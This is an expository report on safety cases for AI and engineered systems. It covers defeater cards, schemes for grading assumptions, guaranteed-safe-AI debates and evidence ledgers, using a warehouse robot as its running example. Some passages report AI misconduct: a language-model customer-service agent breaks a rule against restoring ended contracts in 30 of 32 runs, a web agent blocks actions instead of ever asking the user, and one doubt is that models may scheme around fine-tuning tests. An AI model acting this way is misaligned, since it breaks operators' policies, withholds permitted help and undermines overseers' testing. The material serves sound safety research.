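| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of development | Glare or partial cloud, in 15% of 100 test missions |
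| Where? | The component and operating conditions | The part that combines the sensor data, in daytime flights with mixed visibility |
| How? | The response, its limits and the remaining risk | Stop the camera pointing near the sun. Some drones can't do this, and the system may still miss an aircraft |

The assumption about sensor noise is an untested statistical premise. "Stationary across environments" means the random errors in the sensor readings follow the same pattern wherever the drone flies. Gohar and colleagues intend this field for premises used to judge the doubt, not for assumptions about the whole system. The premise affects how far the drone card's own figures apply. If the 100 missions were independent and alike, a frequency of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23%. But this interval applies only to missions like those tested, and the sensors might disagree much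 more often over the sea or in snow.

The card contains a reason to doubt the assumption. The problem appears in glare and partial cloud, which suggests that sensor errors depend on the surroundings. The drone's engineers could replace the assumption with a weaker one, as with the robot's original assumption of exact exchangeability. For instance, they could assume that noise at a new site is at most twice the noise in the test flights. Operators could then measure the noise at each site before relying on the card.

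Writing the premise down makes this kind of criticism possible. But the form has no field for the reason behind the premise, so a reader can't tell whether the writers had sensor measurements from other places, knew some relevant physics or just assumed it. The drone card also lists no event that should prompt a new assessment, although the doubt is unresolved and one of the 16 criteria is to list such events.

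The second example concerns a DNA circuit that must record the order in which chemical signals arrive. Its timing depends partly on toeholds, the short stretches where one strand first attaches to another. The card records an assumption that shortening the toeholds makes the circuit more robust without causing more false activations. It marks the doubt about timing as mitigated, partly because the researchers chose toeholds of 5 to 7 DNA units. But according to the same card, the problem occurred consistently with toeholds of 6 to 7 units. The researchers also adjusted the chemical concentrations, which may explain why the longer toeholds became acceptable, but the card contains no explanation of the overlap. A reviewer can notice the overlap because both figures are on one form, though the writers could fill in every field without resolving it.

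Gohar and colleagues report that the form made them think harder about how a claim could fail, whereas some published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They have released 12 more cards covering seven systems, which shows that they can use the form in different fields. They leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that other teams would find more assumptions with it or find them sooner.

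### Choosing doubts to look rigorous

Gohar and colleagues warn that teams could practise "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a safety case look robust. The robot's engineers could fill in a separate card for each wheel and none for the contractor. A reviewer who saw four well-documented doubts, all resolved, might conclude that the engineers had searched thoroughly.

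A reviewer can catch some misclassified doubts by comparing the severity stated on a card with the reasons given, but is much less likely to notice a doubt that has no card. Gohar and colleagues suggest criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and failure histories, and third-party assessments. Searching the logs could reveal that floor work had disturbed the robot before, but it would not help with a kind of change that had never happened.

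*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that three groups look for doubts in a safety case, one after another. The team that wrote the case goes first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company go next, followed by outsiders. The reasoning is that developers want the system to pass, so somebody else should try to find faults. The paper cites a practitioner's report of a missile defence system in which an external review discovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant credited the discovery partly to the reviewers not being biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

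This is one anecdote, but it fits the Nimrod case, where people already believed that the aircraft was safe. As with lawyers, opposite biases may correct each other when both sides know the relevant facts. But if neither the robot's engineers nor their challengers have heard about the new floor, neither side will bring it up.

### Which doubt to investigate first

A determined search can produce more doubts than a team can investigate at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* ranks them by four factors: how much a doubt could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it could break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The paper applies the ranking to a fragment of its safety case about AI misuse in cyber attacks.

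To estimate how likely each doubt was to be right, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if their estimates were close together. The results for three of the eight doubts were:

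- **Serious attacks may remain undisclosed:** 69%.
- **Developers have reasons not to shut a system down:** 67%.
- **Models may scheme and get around the fine-tuning used to test them:** 19%.

Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, and each had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions. The estimates are therefore of little use for ranking those seven doubts, so the order has to come mainly from the other factors. The repetitions show only that the procedure is consistent, since copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whatever roles they play.

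The researchers checked the procedure on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found it better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, for example by answering 40% to every question when 40% of all the events happen. The models' estimates were less extreme than the human ones, so good calibration alone is weak evidence that the models can pick out the doubts most likely to be right.

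The fragment also shows why one untestable premise can dominate the ranking. Its calculation uses seven estimated probabilities, and each would have to be about 99.3% for an overall confidence of 95%. If the team can't justify more than 90% for one premise, the overall confidence can't exceed 90%, however much work goes into the other six.

Ranking the doubts by how much work they take to resolve can produce the opposite order. If the robot's engineers always start with the easiest doubts, they may reach the one about unforeseen changes only after the robot is built and the aisles are fixed. They should decide early whether they can tolerate that doubt, because widening the aisles or lowering the top speed is cheaper then.

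The cyber case has a similar difficulty. Nobody can test an AI system for attacks that nobody has imagined, so its safety case relies on monitoring to detect them after release. Accepting any remaining doubt about the monitoring requires a risk estimate, but the risk comes from those same unimagined attacks. The paper suggests more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from whatever happens. A low top speed serves the same purpose for the warehouse robot.

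### From noticing a premise to preventing harm

None of these studies followed a safety case through to a decision. Noticing an assumption prevents harm only if somebody records it, a reviewer takes it seriously and the design or its use changes. The Nimrod's safety case failed at the later stages, because people signed it off even though its open hazards were visible.

Researchers could test several of these stages in one experiment. They could remove a known assumption from a finished safety case and give the case to two groups of reviewers, one with Defeater Cards and one without. They would then count how many reviewers in each group found the missing assumption, how many false alarms each group raised, and how many of those who found the assumption would still approve the system. Safety cases for systems that later failed would work even better, if the reviewers didn't know about the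 failures.

Measuring harm directly would be much harder. Suppose an overlooked assumption causes a serious accident in one system in 100, and cards halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 systems in each group for years.

It is also hard to know how many assumptions a search has missed. One method ecologists use to count animals would work here. If the mechanics list 20 doubts and a group of outsiders lists 15, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The two groups have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. This calculation itself makes two statistical assumptions, that the groups searched independently and that every doubt was equally easy to find. If both groups worked from the same checklist, 14 of their doubts might match. They would then have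 found 21 between them, and the estimated total would also be about 21, so their lists would look complete because the groups had thought alike.

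## From 2013: grading premises by the knowledge behind them

After a team records an assumption, reviewers still need to know how well founded it is. They can't judge this from a probability alone, so risk analysts have developed schemes that separately grade the knowledge behind an assumption.

### Assumption deviation risk

In 2013 the risk researcher Terje Aven introduced the term "assumption deviation risk" for the risk that reality departs from what an analysis assumes. A chapter in the book *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* explains how to assess this risk. Analysts consider how reality might deviate and with what consequences, how uncertain both are, and what knowledge these judgements rest on.

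The chapter's example is a ferry terminal in Norway that refuels ships with liquefied natural gas. The analysts assume that four people take part in refuelling, and think it unlikely that the number will be one lower or two higher. One person fewer would hardly change the calculated risk, but two more would change it a lot.

In symbols, x₀ is the assumed value and R(x₀) is the calculated risk, such as the expected number of deaths per year. For each possible deviation dᵢ, the analysts estimate a probability pᵢ and an effect, which is the difference between R(x₀ + dᵢ) and R(x₀). They then grade the knowledge behind all these estimates. Under criteria that Roger Flage and Aven published in 2009, knowledge is strong only if it meets every relevant condition:

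- **Understanding:** the analysts understand the phenomena well, and their models predict accurately enough.
- **Data:** they have a lot of reliable data.
- **Agreement:** experts broadly agree.
- **Realism:** the assumptions are very reasonable.

The last condition covers assumptions that underlie the one under review. For example, analysts who take a failure rate from historical records also assume that the records apply to the future. How this second assumption affects the grade depends on how reasonable the analysts find it.

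### Berner and Flage's six settings

*Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions* (Berner and Flage, 2016) presents a method for deciding how much work to put into each assumption. The analyst judges whether a deviation from the assumption is likely, whether it would change the result much, and whether the knowledge behind these two judgements is strong. The analyst then uses the answers to assign the assumption to one of six settings.

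In 2017 they added actions for the period after the risk assessment, adapted from a planning method developed for the US Army. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns of a change in the assumption. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. A contingency action is what people do once the assumption has failed.

| Setting | Deviation likely? | Large effect? | Knowledge | Treatment in the risk assessment | Main follow-up |
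|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | No | No | Strong | Report the risk and list the assumption as non-critical | Check that the knowledge really is strong |
| II | No | No | Not strong | Report the risk and highlight the weaker knowledge | Signpost |
| III | Only one of the two | Only one of the two | Strong | Add an assumption deviation risk assessment, or treat as V | Check that the knowledge really is strong |
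| IV | Only one of the two | Only one of the two | Not strong | As III, if necessary with ranges of probabilities, or treat as VI | Signpost if the effect is large, shaping if deviation is likely |
| V | Yes | Yes | Strong | Replace the assumed value with a probability distribution and average the risk over it | Shaping, hedging and contingency |
| VI | Yes | Yes | Not strong | As V, with a deviation risk assessment of any new assumption, or calculate a range | Shaping, hedging and contingency |

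Settings I and II lead to the same reported risk and differ only in the knowledge behind it. At the terminal, the assumption that nobody does welding or similar hot work during refuelling is in Setting I, so the analysts only need to check that the operating procedures ban such work. The assumed rate at which people ignite a gas cloud is in Setting II, so staff should also watch incident reports for violations of the smoking ban.

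An assumption about the wind would be in Setting V. The terminal's analysts avoided it by using weather statistics to calculate the risk across many wind speeds and directions. This replaced a premise that was probably false with a new assumption that was easier to defend, that the statistics apply to the terminal's site.

Setting VI includes the assumption that staff can detect and stop a leak within 90 seconds. Some of those involved expected 36 seconds, but the analyst thought a much longer time was quite possible. The chapter suggests a range from 36 to 300 seconds. The lower limit is 30 seconds for fast gas detectors plus 6 for an automatic valve. The chapter admits that the upper limit is somewhat arbitrary, so the dangerous end of the range has less support. As a shaping action, the company could make the assumed response time a requirement for suppliers. Valve tests and emergency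 exercises could then act as signposts.

The method therefore lets analysts act on a weak premise as well as describe it. But the chapter gives no fixed thresholds for a "likely" deviation or a "large" effect. It also treats assumptions one at a time, so analysts could miss the combined effect of extra workers and extra ignition sources.

### Turning several scores into one grade

In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues aim for a more standard procedure, which they apply to flooding at a nuclear power plant. For each assumption, they calculate a margin, which is how far the assumption can deviate before the decision changes. The factor of 2.5 for the warehouse robot is such a margin. They then use decision diagrams to assign the assumption one of three levels of criticality, based on the margin and other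 judgements, including the likelihood and size of a deviation and the strength of knowledge.

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues grade knowledge by adding the experts' competence to the four older criteria, scoring each from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), and taking a weighted average. With equal weights, an assumption that scores 1 for data and 3 for everything else averages 2.6, as does one that scores 1 for understanding and 3 for everything else. The grade alone therefore doesn't show whether an assumption needs measurements or an explanation.

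The method also leaves out assumptions about a model's structure and assumptions that analysts can't express as numbers. It would probably exclude exact exchangeability for that reason, but it might cover the robot's weaker assumption, which includes a factor of 2.5.

Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025), in *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, applied simpler rules to a published flood-risk map of Bergen, Norway. They found 23 assumptions and scored the knowledge behind each as low, medium or high on the four criteria. An assumption was low risk if it had at least two high scores and no low ones, medium risk if it had at most one low score, and high risk if it had at least one low score and no high ones. The result was 10 low-risk, 7 medium-risk and 6 high-risk assumptions.

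Some of the 23 were statistical premises about the future. One was that present-day data on storm surges are relevant to later floods, which the study rated high risk because the climate is changing. Another was that data from 2015 to 2018 are suitable for analysing future floods. The study rated this only medium risk, although the researchers remarked that even the 2018 data might already be old.

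Four criteria with three possible scores each allow 81 combinations, and 22 of them fit none of the three rules. For example, the rules don't cover two high scores and two low ones, which could describe a premise with good physical theory behind it but no data and no agreement among experts. Many untestable premises are mixed in this way, so a rule for combining scores should be able to grade them.

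### True, false or uncertain

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) makes strength of knowledge part of a safety case. Assessors treat a claim as true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise treat it as uncertain. The structure, including sideclaims and defeaters, comes from Assurance 2.0.

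Hafver and colleagues replace the older criteria for strong knowledge with four that suit individual claims:

- **Direction:** the evidence consistently supports one answer, and there is enough representative evidence to rely on. Somebody has also looked for counter-evidence.
- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for biases and tacit assumptions.
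- **Source:** the assessors trust the source and see no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence.
- **Method:** the people who collected the evidence used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved a new method.

If the knowledge behind a claim is not strong, assessors can still treat the claim as true by marking it as an assumption, but only if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Assessors may also make the safety case conditional on somebody else doing this. If none of this is possible, they mark the claim as uncertain or break it down further.

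They then work out the broader claims from the lowest ones. "And" is true if every part is true, false if any part is false, and otherwise uncertain. "Or" is true if any part is true, false if every part is false, and otherwise uncertain. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves uncertain unchanged. Hafver and colleagues add a new rule for a step with a sideclaim:

| Value of the narrower claims | If the sideclaim is true | If the sideclaim is uncertain or false |
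|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain |

The right-hand column is sensible, because if nobody knows whether a step is sound, the narrower claims can't settle the broader one. The "False" at the bottom of the middle column is more doubtful. As Bloomfield and Rushby had warned, a claim can still be true when its support fails. For example, a robot with a broken bumper may still be safe. The rule works only if the sideclaim also guarantees that the broader claim can't be true without the narrower ones.

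### The crack-detection example

Hafver and colleagues apply the rules to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure:

1. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up.
2. The narrower claim is that, on a set of test images, the tool's hit rate is on a par with that of an expert looking at the same images. The test results are clear and the assessors trust them, so this claim is true.
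3. The sideclaim is that an expert's performance on the images represents performance in a physical inspection.
4. Two supporting claims cause no difficulty. The assessors suppose that they have strong knowledge that the test images are distributed like the images from real inspections. They treat it as an assumption that the photographs cover at least as much of the structure as a planned physical inspection would, because they can control and check this.
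5. A defeater remains, that experts may find more cracks on the real structure than in photographs. The assessors don't know whether this is so, which makes the sideclaim uncertain.
6. The top claim is therefore uncertain too.

Good test results can't outweigh the defeater, though they might if the assessors averaged scores. The assessors can also see from the outcome that their next step is to have experts inspect some structures and then look at photographs of the same places.

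The example leaves out statistical premises about the future, which are harder to assess. Its claim about the distribution of images concerns past inspections, so the assessors can compare the two sets of images. They couldn't do this for next year's inspections. A premise about the future would have to qualify as an assumption that somebody controls, or stay uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues recommend rejecting any argument that still contains uncertainty. Applied strictly, this rule would block every safety case that depends on the absence of unforeseen changes, even if failures would do little damage. Assurance 2.0 handles such cases better, because assessors can accept a doubt when its risk is low enough. A developer under pressure might also get around the stricter rule by making the customer responsible for the difficult premise, which would make the top claim formally true whether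 or not the customer could control anything.

The paper mentions a way to turn the new rule into a probability formula, P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B)), where A stands for the narrower claims and B for the sideclaim. Hafver and colleagues warn against using it, because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. They haven't yet tested their method on a real safety case.

### How directly evidence concerns a world model

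A survey from October 2026 grades evidence in a different way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, cover 163 works and record how directly each result concerns a learned world model:

- **E1, direct evidence:** researchers evaluated the world model itself, or its specific contribution to learning, planning or monitoring.
- **E2, interface evidence:** they evaluated a neighbouring component that could pass on a world model's errors, such as a separate program that predicts the paths of other cars.
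- **E3, system evidence:** they evaluated a complete agent or controller without isolating the effect of the world model.
- **E4, background evidence:** the source explains terms or a general mechanism, or summarises other research.

Wang and colleagues stress that E1 is not better than E3. They separately record how far a result reaches, from the model's predictions through planning and behaviour to sustained operation. For example, OccWorld is a world model that predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Its developers evaluated those predictions and the routes planned from them, but did not test a car driving those routes. This evidence is E1 and reaches only as far as planning. A trial of a complete robot could reach behaviour and still be E3, because nobody could tell whether the world model had made the robot safe.

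The grades apply to evidence, so they don't show whether a premise is well founded. Wang and colleagues discuss several E1 studies of how gaps in training data affect world models, but note that they don't show that any particular dataset covers rare hazards. A safety case could cite these studies next to the claim "our data are representative", correctly label them E1, and still have no support for the claim.

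They also ask that every result include its operating assumptions, model version, measurement and test conditions. If any of these is missing, they mark the claim as incomplete. Readers can then see which assumptions a result depends on, but not what supports those assumptions.

### A ledger for language-model agents

The other proposal from October 2026 concerns AI agents that use language models. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a ledger that lists each requirement, the deployment it applies to and the evidence that would satisfy it. A deployment is a specific combination of model, instructions, policies, tools, permissions and surroundings. Evidence from one deployment doesn't count for another without a separate argument.

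Each result in the ledger must be an exact guarantee for every run, a count on a named set of test runs, or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Each requirement is then classed as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. "Addressed" means an available method could in principle provide the right kind of evidence.

Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs in which an agent handled telephone customers simulated by another language model. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after it has seen a record that the contract has ended. The situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 as successes. A gate that checks each action before it happens would have refused all 30. Part of the ledger reads as follows:

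| Requirement | Deployment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one tool call per message | Original | Established for the 456 runs | No violations |
| No restoration after a record of an ended contract | Original | Addressed, not established | 30 violations |
| The same rule | With the gate | Established, on stated conditions | The gate refuses the action |
| No restoration if the contract has really ended | Either | Unaddressed | No method can see the true state of the contract |
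| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Either | Unaddressed | Nobody has set up a method that provides one |
| Rules that nobody has listed | Either | Unaddressed | They are outside the list |

Like the premise about the two warehouses with identical histories, the fourth row is untestable because two runs can produce the same records even when the contracts differ.

The agent never made more than one tool call per message in 456 runs, which were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 2.6%. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic. Applying either figure to real customers also requires the premise that they resemble the simulated ones. The ledger can list that premise as an assumption, but it has no grade for the reasons behind it.

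In 49 of the runs, no method flagged a failure. Huang doesn't count these runs as evidence that the agent followed the policy, because the methods would also miss any kind of failure that none of them checks for.

### Do the schemes keep the grounds apart?

Each of these schemes only partly shows a reviewer whether a premise rests on tests, domain knowledge or argument alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) offers a contrasting framework, in which each level covers a lot at once. It grades whole claims about robots and other physical AI systems from T0, for no substantiated trustworthiness, to T5, for trustworthiness that lasts through controlled changes.

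| Scheme | What people grade | What happens to the different grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Berner and Flage | An assumption | Data and understanding get separate scores, which then become "strong" or "not strong" |
| Bani-Mustafa and colleagues | An assumption with a numerical effect | The scores become an average, and then part of a criticality level |
| Hafver and colleagues | A claim or defeater | They become one of three values, with a mark for assumptions |
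| Wang and colleagues | A research result | The grade depends on what researchers studied, not on the ground of a premise |
| Huang | A requirement for one deployment | Exact guarantees, test counts and risk limits stay apart, but assumptions get no grade |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | A claim about a deployed system | Evidence, capability, safety and governance all contribute to one level |

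An older tool, the "pedigree matrix", comes closest to keeping the grounds apart. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed it in 1990 for scientific information used in policy, and *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* reproduces it. The matrix has separate columns for theory, data, acceptance by peers and agreement among colleagues, each scored from 0 to 4. In the data column, experiments score 4, field data 3 and educated guesses 1. In the theory column, established theory scores 4 and mere definitions 0. The book also shows how to draw such scores on a radar diagram, so that readers can see each one instead of an average.

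Even the matrix has no column for recording that a premise rests on argument alone. Readers have to infer this from low scores for both theory and data, and the premise could still score well for agreement if the argument is persuasive. Many experts may agree with a premise only because none of them has thought of a counterexample.

Distinguishing the grounds for premises matters because they fail in different ways. Support from past tests weakens when conditions change, but a physical limit applies as long as the physics is right. If both premises are graded "moderate", a reviewer can't tell from the grades which one to re-examine when a contractor lays a new floor. A single grade still helps reviewers decide which of 100 assumptions to look at first, so a safety case could record both the grade and the ground.

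### Are the grades too subjective?

People have to judge whether data are "reliable" or an assumption is "very reasonable", and two careful people may disagree. Specialists also dispute the schemes themselves. Goerlandt and Reniers wrote *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (2017) in reply to Flage and Aven, who had criticized how Goerlandt and Reniers assessed uncertainty in risk diagrams.

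There is little evidence about how often raters agree. Eisinger and colleagues report that their categories worked rather well, but that some ambiguity remained because the criteria overlapped and people interpreted the terms subjectively. They don't report how often two people gave the same score. If two raters assigned the three risk levels at random, in the proportions found for Bergen, they would agree on about 35% of the assumptions. A study would have to find much higher agreement than that to show that the grades are reliable.

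The ferry terminal is a small example of the difficulty. The analysts assume a certain strength of sunlight when a leak occurs, and the knowledge behind this assumption scores 3 on two criteria and 2 on the other two. Strong knowledge has to meet every relevant condition, so the grade should be "not strong", but one table in *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* treats it as strong. An earlier passage in the same chapter treats it as not strong. For the number of people near the terminal, the passage treats the knowledge as strong and the table treats it as not strong, so the chapter may have swapped two labels. Readers could not detect such a slip if the chapter gave only the final grades.

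Agreement between raters would not show that the grades are right, either. Huang had a second program written to check the 20 rules, and its results matched the first program's on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. Both programs were based on the same interpretation of the rules, so the match shows only that the code is probably correct. Similarly, two raters from one company may agree because they share a tacit assumption. Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, note that a tacit belief about how a system works can affect a probability even when nobody has written down any assumption.

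The harm a subjective grade can do depends on how the method uses it. In Berner and Flage's method, a wrong grade for knowledge may mean that nobody sets up a signpost. Under the rules of Hafver and colleagues, one assessor's doubt about a single claim can cause the whole safety case to be rated uncertain, and one assessor's overconfidence can cause it to be rated true. Evidence that assessors agree is therefore more urgent for Hafver and colleagues' method.

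Raters have to use subjective judgement when nobody can test a premise, but separate scores at least let them find out why they disagree. If one rater scores the data 3 and another scores them 1, the two can look at the measurements together.

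## From 2024: a safety case for a learned world model, premise by premise

Raters can only score a premise that somebody has written down, and a system that plans with a learned world model has many premises to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, is a useful place to start because it splits the argument for such a system into three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
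- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The system's outputs are released only if they pass this check. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, contrasts this with the usual practice of testing a system for unsafe behaviour and patching any that is found.

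For the warehouse robot, the world model predicts the path each plan would produce. The specification is that the robot never touches a shelf. The verifier widens the predicted path by 30 centimetres on each side and uses the floor plan to check that the widened path is clear. A plan that passes comes with a proof that the robot won't touch a shelf if it stays within 30 centimetres of its predicted position and the shelves are where the floor plan shows them.

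The proof is valid even if the world model is poor. But it assumes that the robot will stay within 30 centimetres and that nobody has moved a shelf, and these premises need support from outside the proof.

### The dispute over the world model

This gap is the main complaint in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the tool did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating all of the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from about 50%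 to 40%.

Dickson also points out that nobody sells a self-driving car with a proof that it won't crash, although companies have invested heavily and lives are at risk. He expects proofs about AI systems in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but she answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anybody knowing the temperature. A model is called a sound overapproximation if the possibilities it allows include everything that can really happen. Such a model can even leave open which probability distribution is correct. The robot's widened path is a simple example, since it doesn't specify where in the band the robot will be.

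A more cautious model is easier to defend, but it rules out a larger number of useful actions, and somebody still has to show that it is cautious enough. Ammann's own example has both problems. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, which is far less work than simulating a human body. She notes that this would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, and that it is too hard for present technology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that acquiring the biological knowledge such proposals require would take something like a thousand years of progress.

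The virus model also has a gap. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model containing only proteins would omit an important interaction, and checking more pairs of proteins would never reveal the omission.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, describes a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce, and a gatekeeper would ensure that the machine produces nothing else. The proof would cover the machine, and the safety of the listed sequences would be a separate premise based on the board's knowledge. This division seems right, because mathematicians can answer the question about the machine, while the safety of the sequences is a question for biologists.

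Ammann would also monitor the system in operation and switch to a backup when observations depart from the model. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can sometimes detect when it is wrong. A commenter who had attended the workshop behind the proposal objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee. The objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed", which readers may take to mean that no conditions remain.

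The same commenter complains that supporters think of well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but of all advanced AI when they discuss why it matters. Ammann, however, thinks the approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots. A warehouse robot is therefore a fairly favourable case.

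The world model still has a learned component, which is harder to justify than a set of equations. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the developers represented with three extra springs fitted to data. This worked well, but nobody had certified how large its errors could be. The warehouse robot's error bound is a statistical substitute for such a certificate, and its reliability depends on its own premises.

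Ammann's most useful reply may be that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. Her critics could accept that and still ask for a list of the assumptions.

### What planners do to model errors

Work from 2025 and 2026 identifies two premises that such a list could easily omit. One concerns the planner, which uses the world model to choose actions. Wang and colleagues warn that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the actions the system takes.

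Suppose warehouse staff set the routes for the robot's 999 calibration runs, but in service the planner compares 20 routes for each job and chooses the one with the largest predicted clearance. Each route has a 1% chance of an error above 12 centimetres, and all such errors make the route look safer than it is. If the errors on the 20 routes are independent, at least one route has such an error in 18% of jobs (1 − 0.99²⁰). The planner will tend to choose that route, so the miss rate could rise from 1% to nearly 18% even though the robot, the floor and the world model have not changed.

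If the errors on the 20 routes are always equal, the choice makes no difference and the miss rate stays at 1%. The robot's engineers need some reason to think the robot is near this end of the range. They argue that most of the error comes from the wheels and the floor, which all the routes share.

Feldman and colleagues' flight-test monitor avoids this difficulty. In every simulated flight, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each, and the monitor doesn't influence the choice of manoeuvre. Only the aircraft's parameters vary, over a range that could come from earlier flights. Feldman and colleagues suggest future work on modelling pilots who react to events. A monitor for such pilots would need a premise about their choices, much as the robot's bound needs one about the planner.

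### What a prediction can leave out

The other easily missed premise is that the model's representation of the world contains everything that safety depends on. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the model no longer represents where the obstacle is, it may predict a clear path. The planner may then choose that path, and a short delay in carrying out its commands may leave too little time to stop. They add that two situations can look equivalent for completing a task but differ in something needed to act safely.

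*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents that use websites. Before such an agent clicks on something, a world model predicts what will happen. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models to be plausible, but a plausible prediction can omit the decisive fact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a software update will install but omit that the update comes from an unverified source.

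In their benchmark, the correct response in each case is to carry out the action, ask the user, or block it. One model carried out only 0.08% of the unsafe actions and blocked 99.90% of the actions it should have blocked, but it never asked the user when asking was right. A low rate of unsafe actions can therefore come from refusing too much, just as a robot can avoid hitting shelves by hardly moving.

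Hu and colleagues also trained models to preserve more of the relevant evidence in their predictions. The predictions could preserve much more evidence while the decisions that depended on that evidence got worse. These results are about websites, so they give no failure rate for robots. They do suggest that a safety case should cover both whether the system records a variable and whether it uses it, since adding a friction sensor won't help a robot whose planner ignores the readings.

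### The robot's premises

The engineers can now write their list. The robot's top speed in this version is 1.2 metres per second.

| Premise | Wording | Ground | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The logged scores are correct, no calibration run was in the training data, and the 990th smallest score is 12 centimetres | Test | A ceiling camera that tracked 50 runs, a comparison of the two sets of runs, and a second calculation |
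| Stability | Apart from wear, the calibration runs are exchangeable with one another | Test, which can refute the premise but not confirm it | A drift test that would almost certainly have detected a doubling of the errors |
| Limits | Speed is at most 1.2 metres per second, load at most 100 kilograms, and the friction coefficient at least 0.2 | Domain knowledge | The physics of braking, the manufacturer's load rating and the maintenance schedule |
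| Similarity | Apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5, errors in service differ in distribution from calibration errors by at most 0.02 | Mainly argument | Reasoning about the planner, a short trial, and the rule about floor work |
| State | The recorded state includes every variable that matters to collisions, and the system uses it | Argument alone | Discussions with staff and mechanics, who could think of no other variable |

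A companion table shows how each premise could turn out to be false.

| Premise | What would refute it | Monitor | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A camera reading that disagrees with the log | Monthly comparison with the camera | The 12-centimetre bound and every figure that uses it |
| Stability | Drift in the scores, or a note of a change halfway through | None, because the calibration period is over | The 0.01 miss rate under calibration conditions |
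| Limits | A reading outside a limit | Speed sensor, scales and a weekly friction measurement | The braking distance, and the wheel trial as evidence about wear |
| Similarity | Errors above 30 centimetres in clearly more than 3% of runs | Counts of errors above 12 and 30 centimetres | The limit on the miss rate in service |
| State | A collision in a run whose records all looked normal | Bumper contacts and reports from staff | The step from a small position error to no collision |

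A small fault in one premise can also weaken another. If the camera showed that the logged scores were 1 centimetre too low, the bound would rise to 13 centimetres. The 30-centimetre clearance would then absorb a factor of only 2.3, not the 2.5 in the similarity premise.

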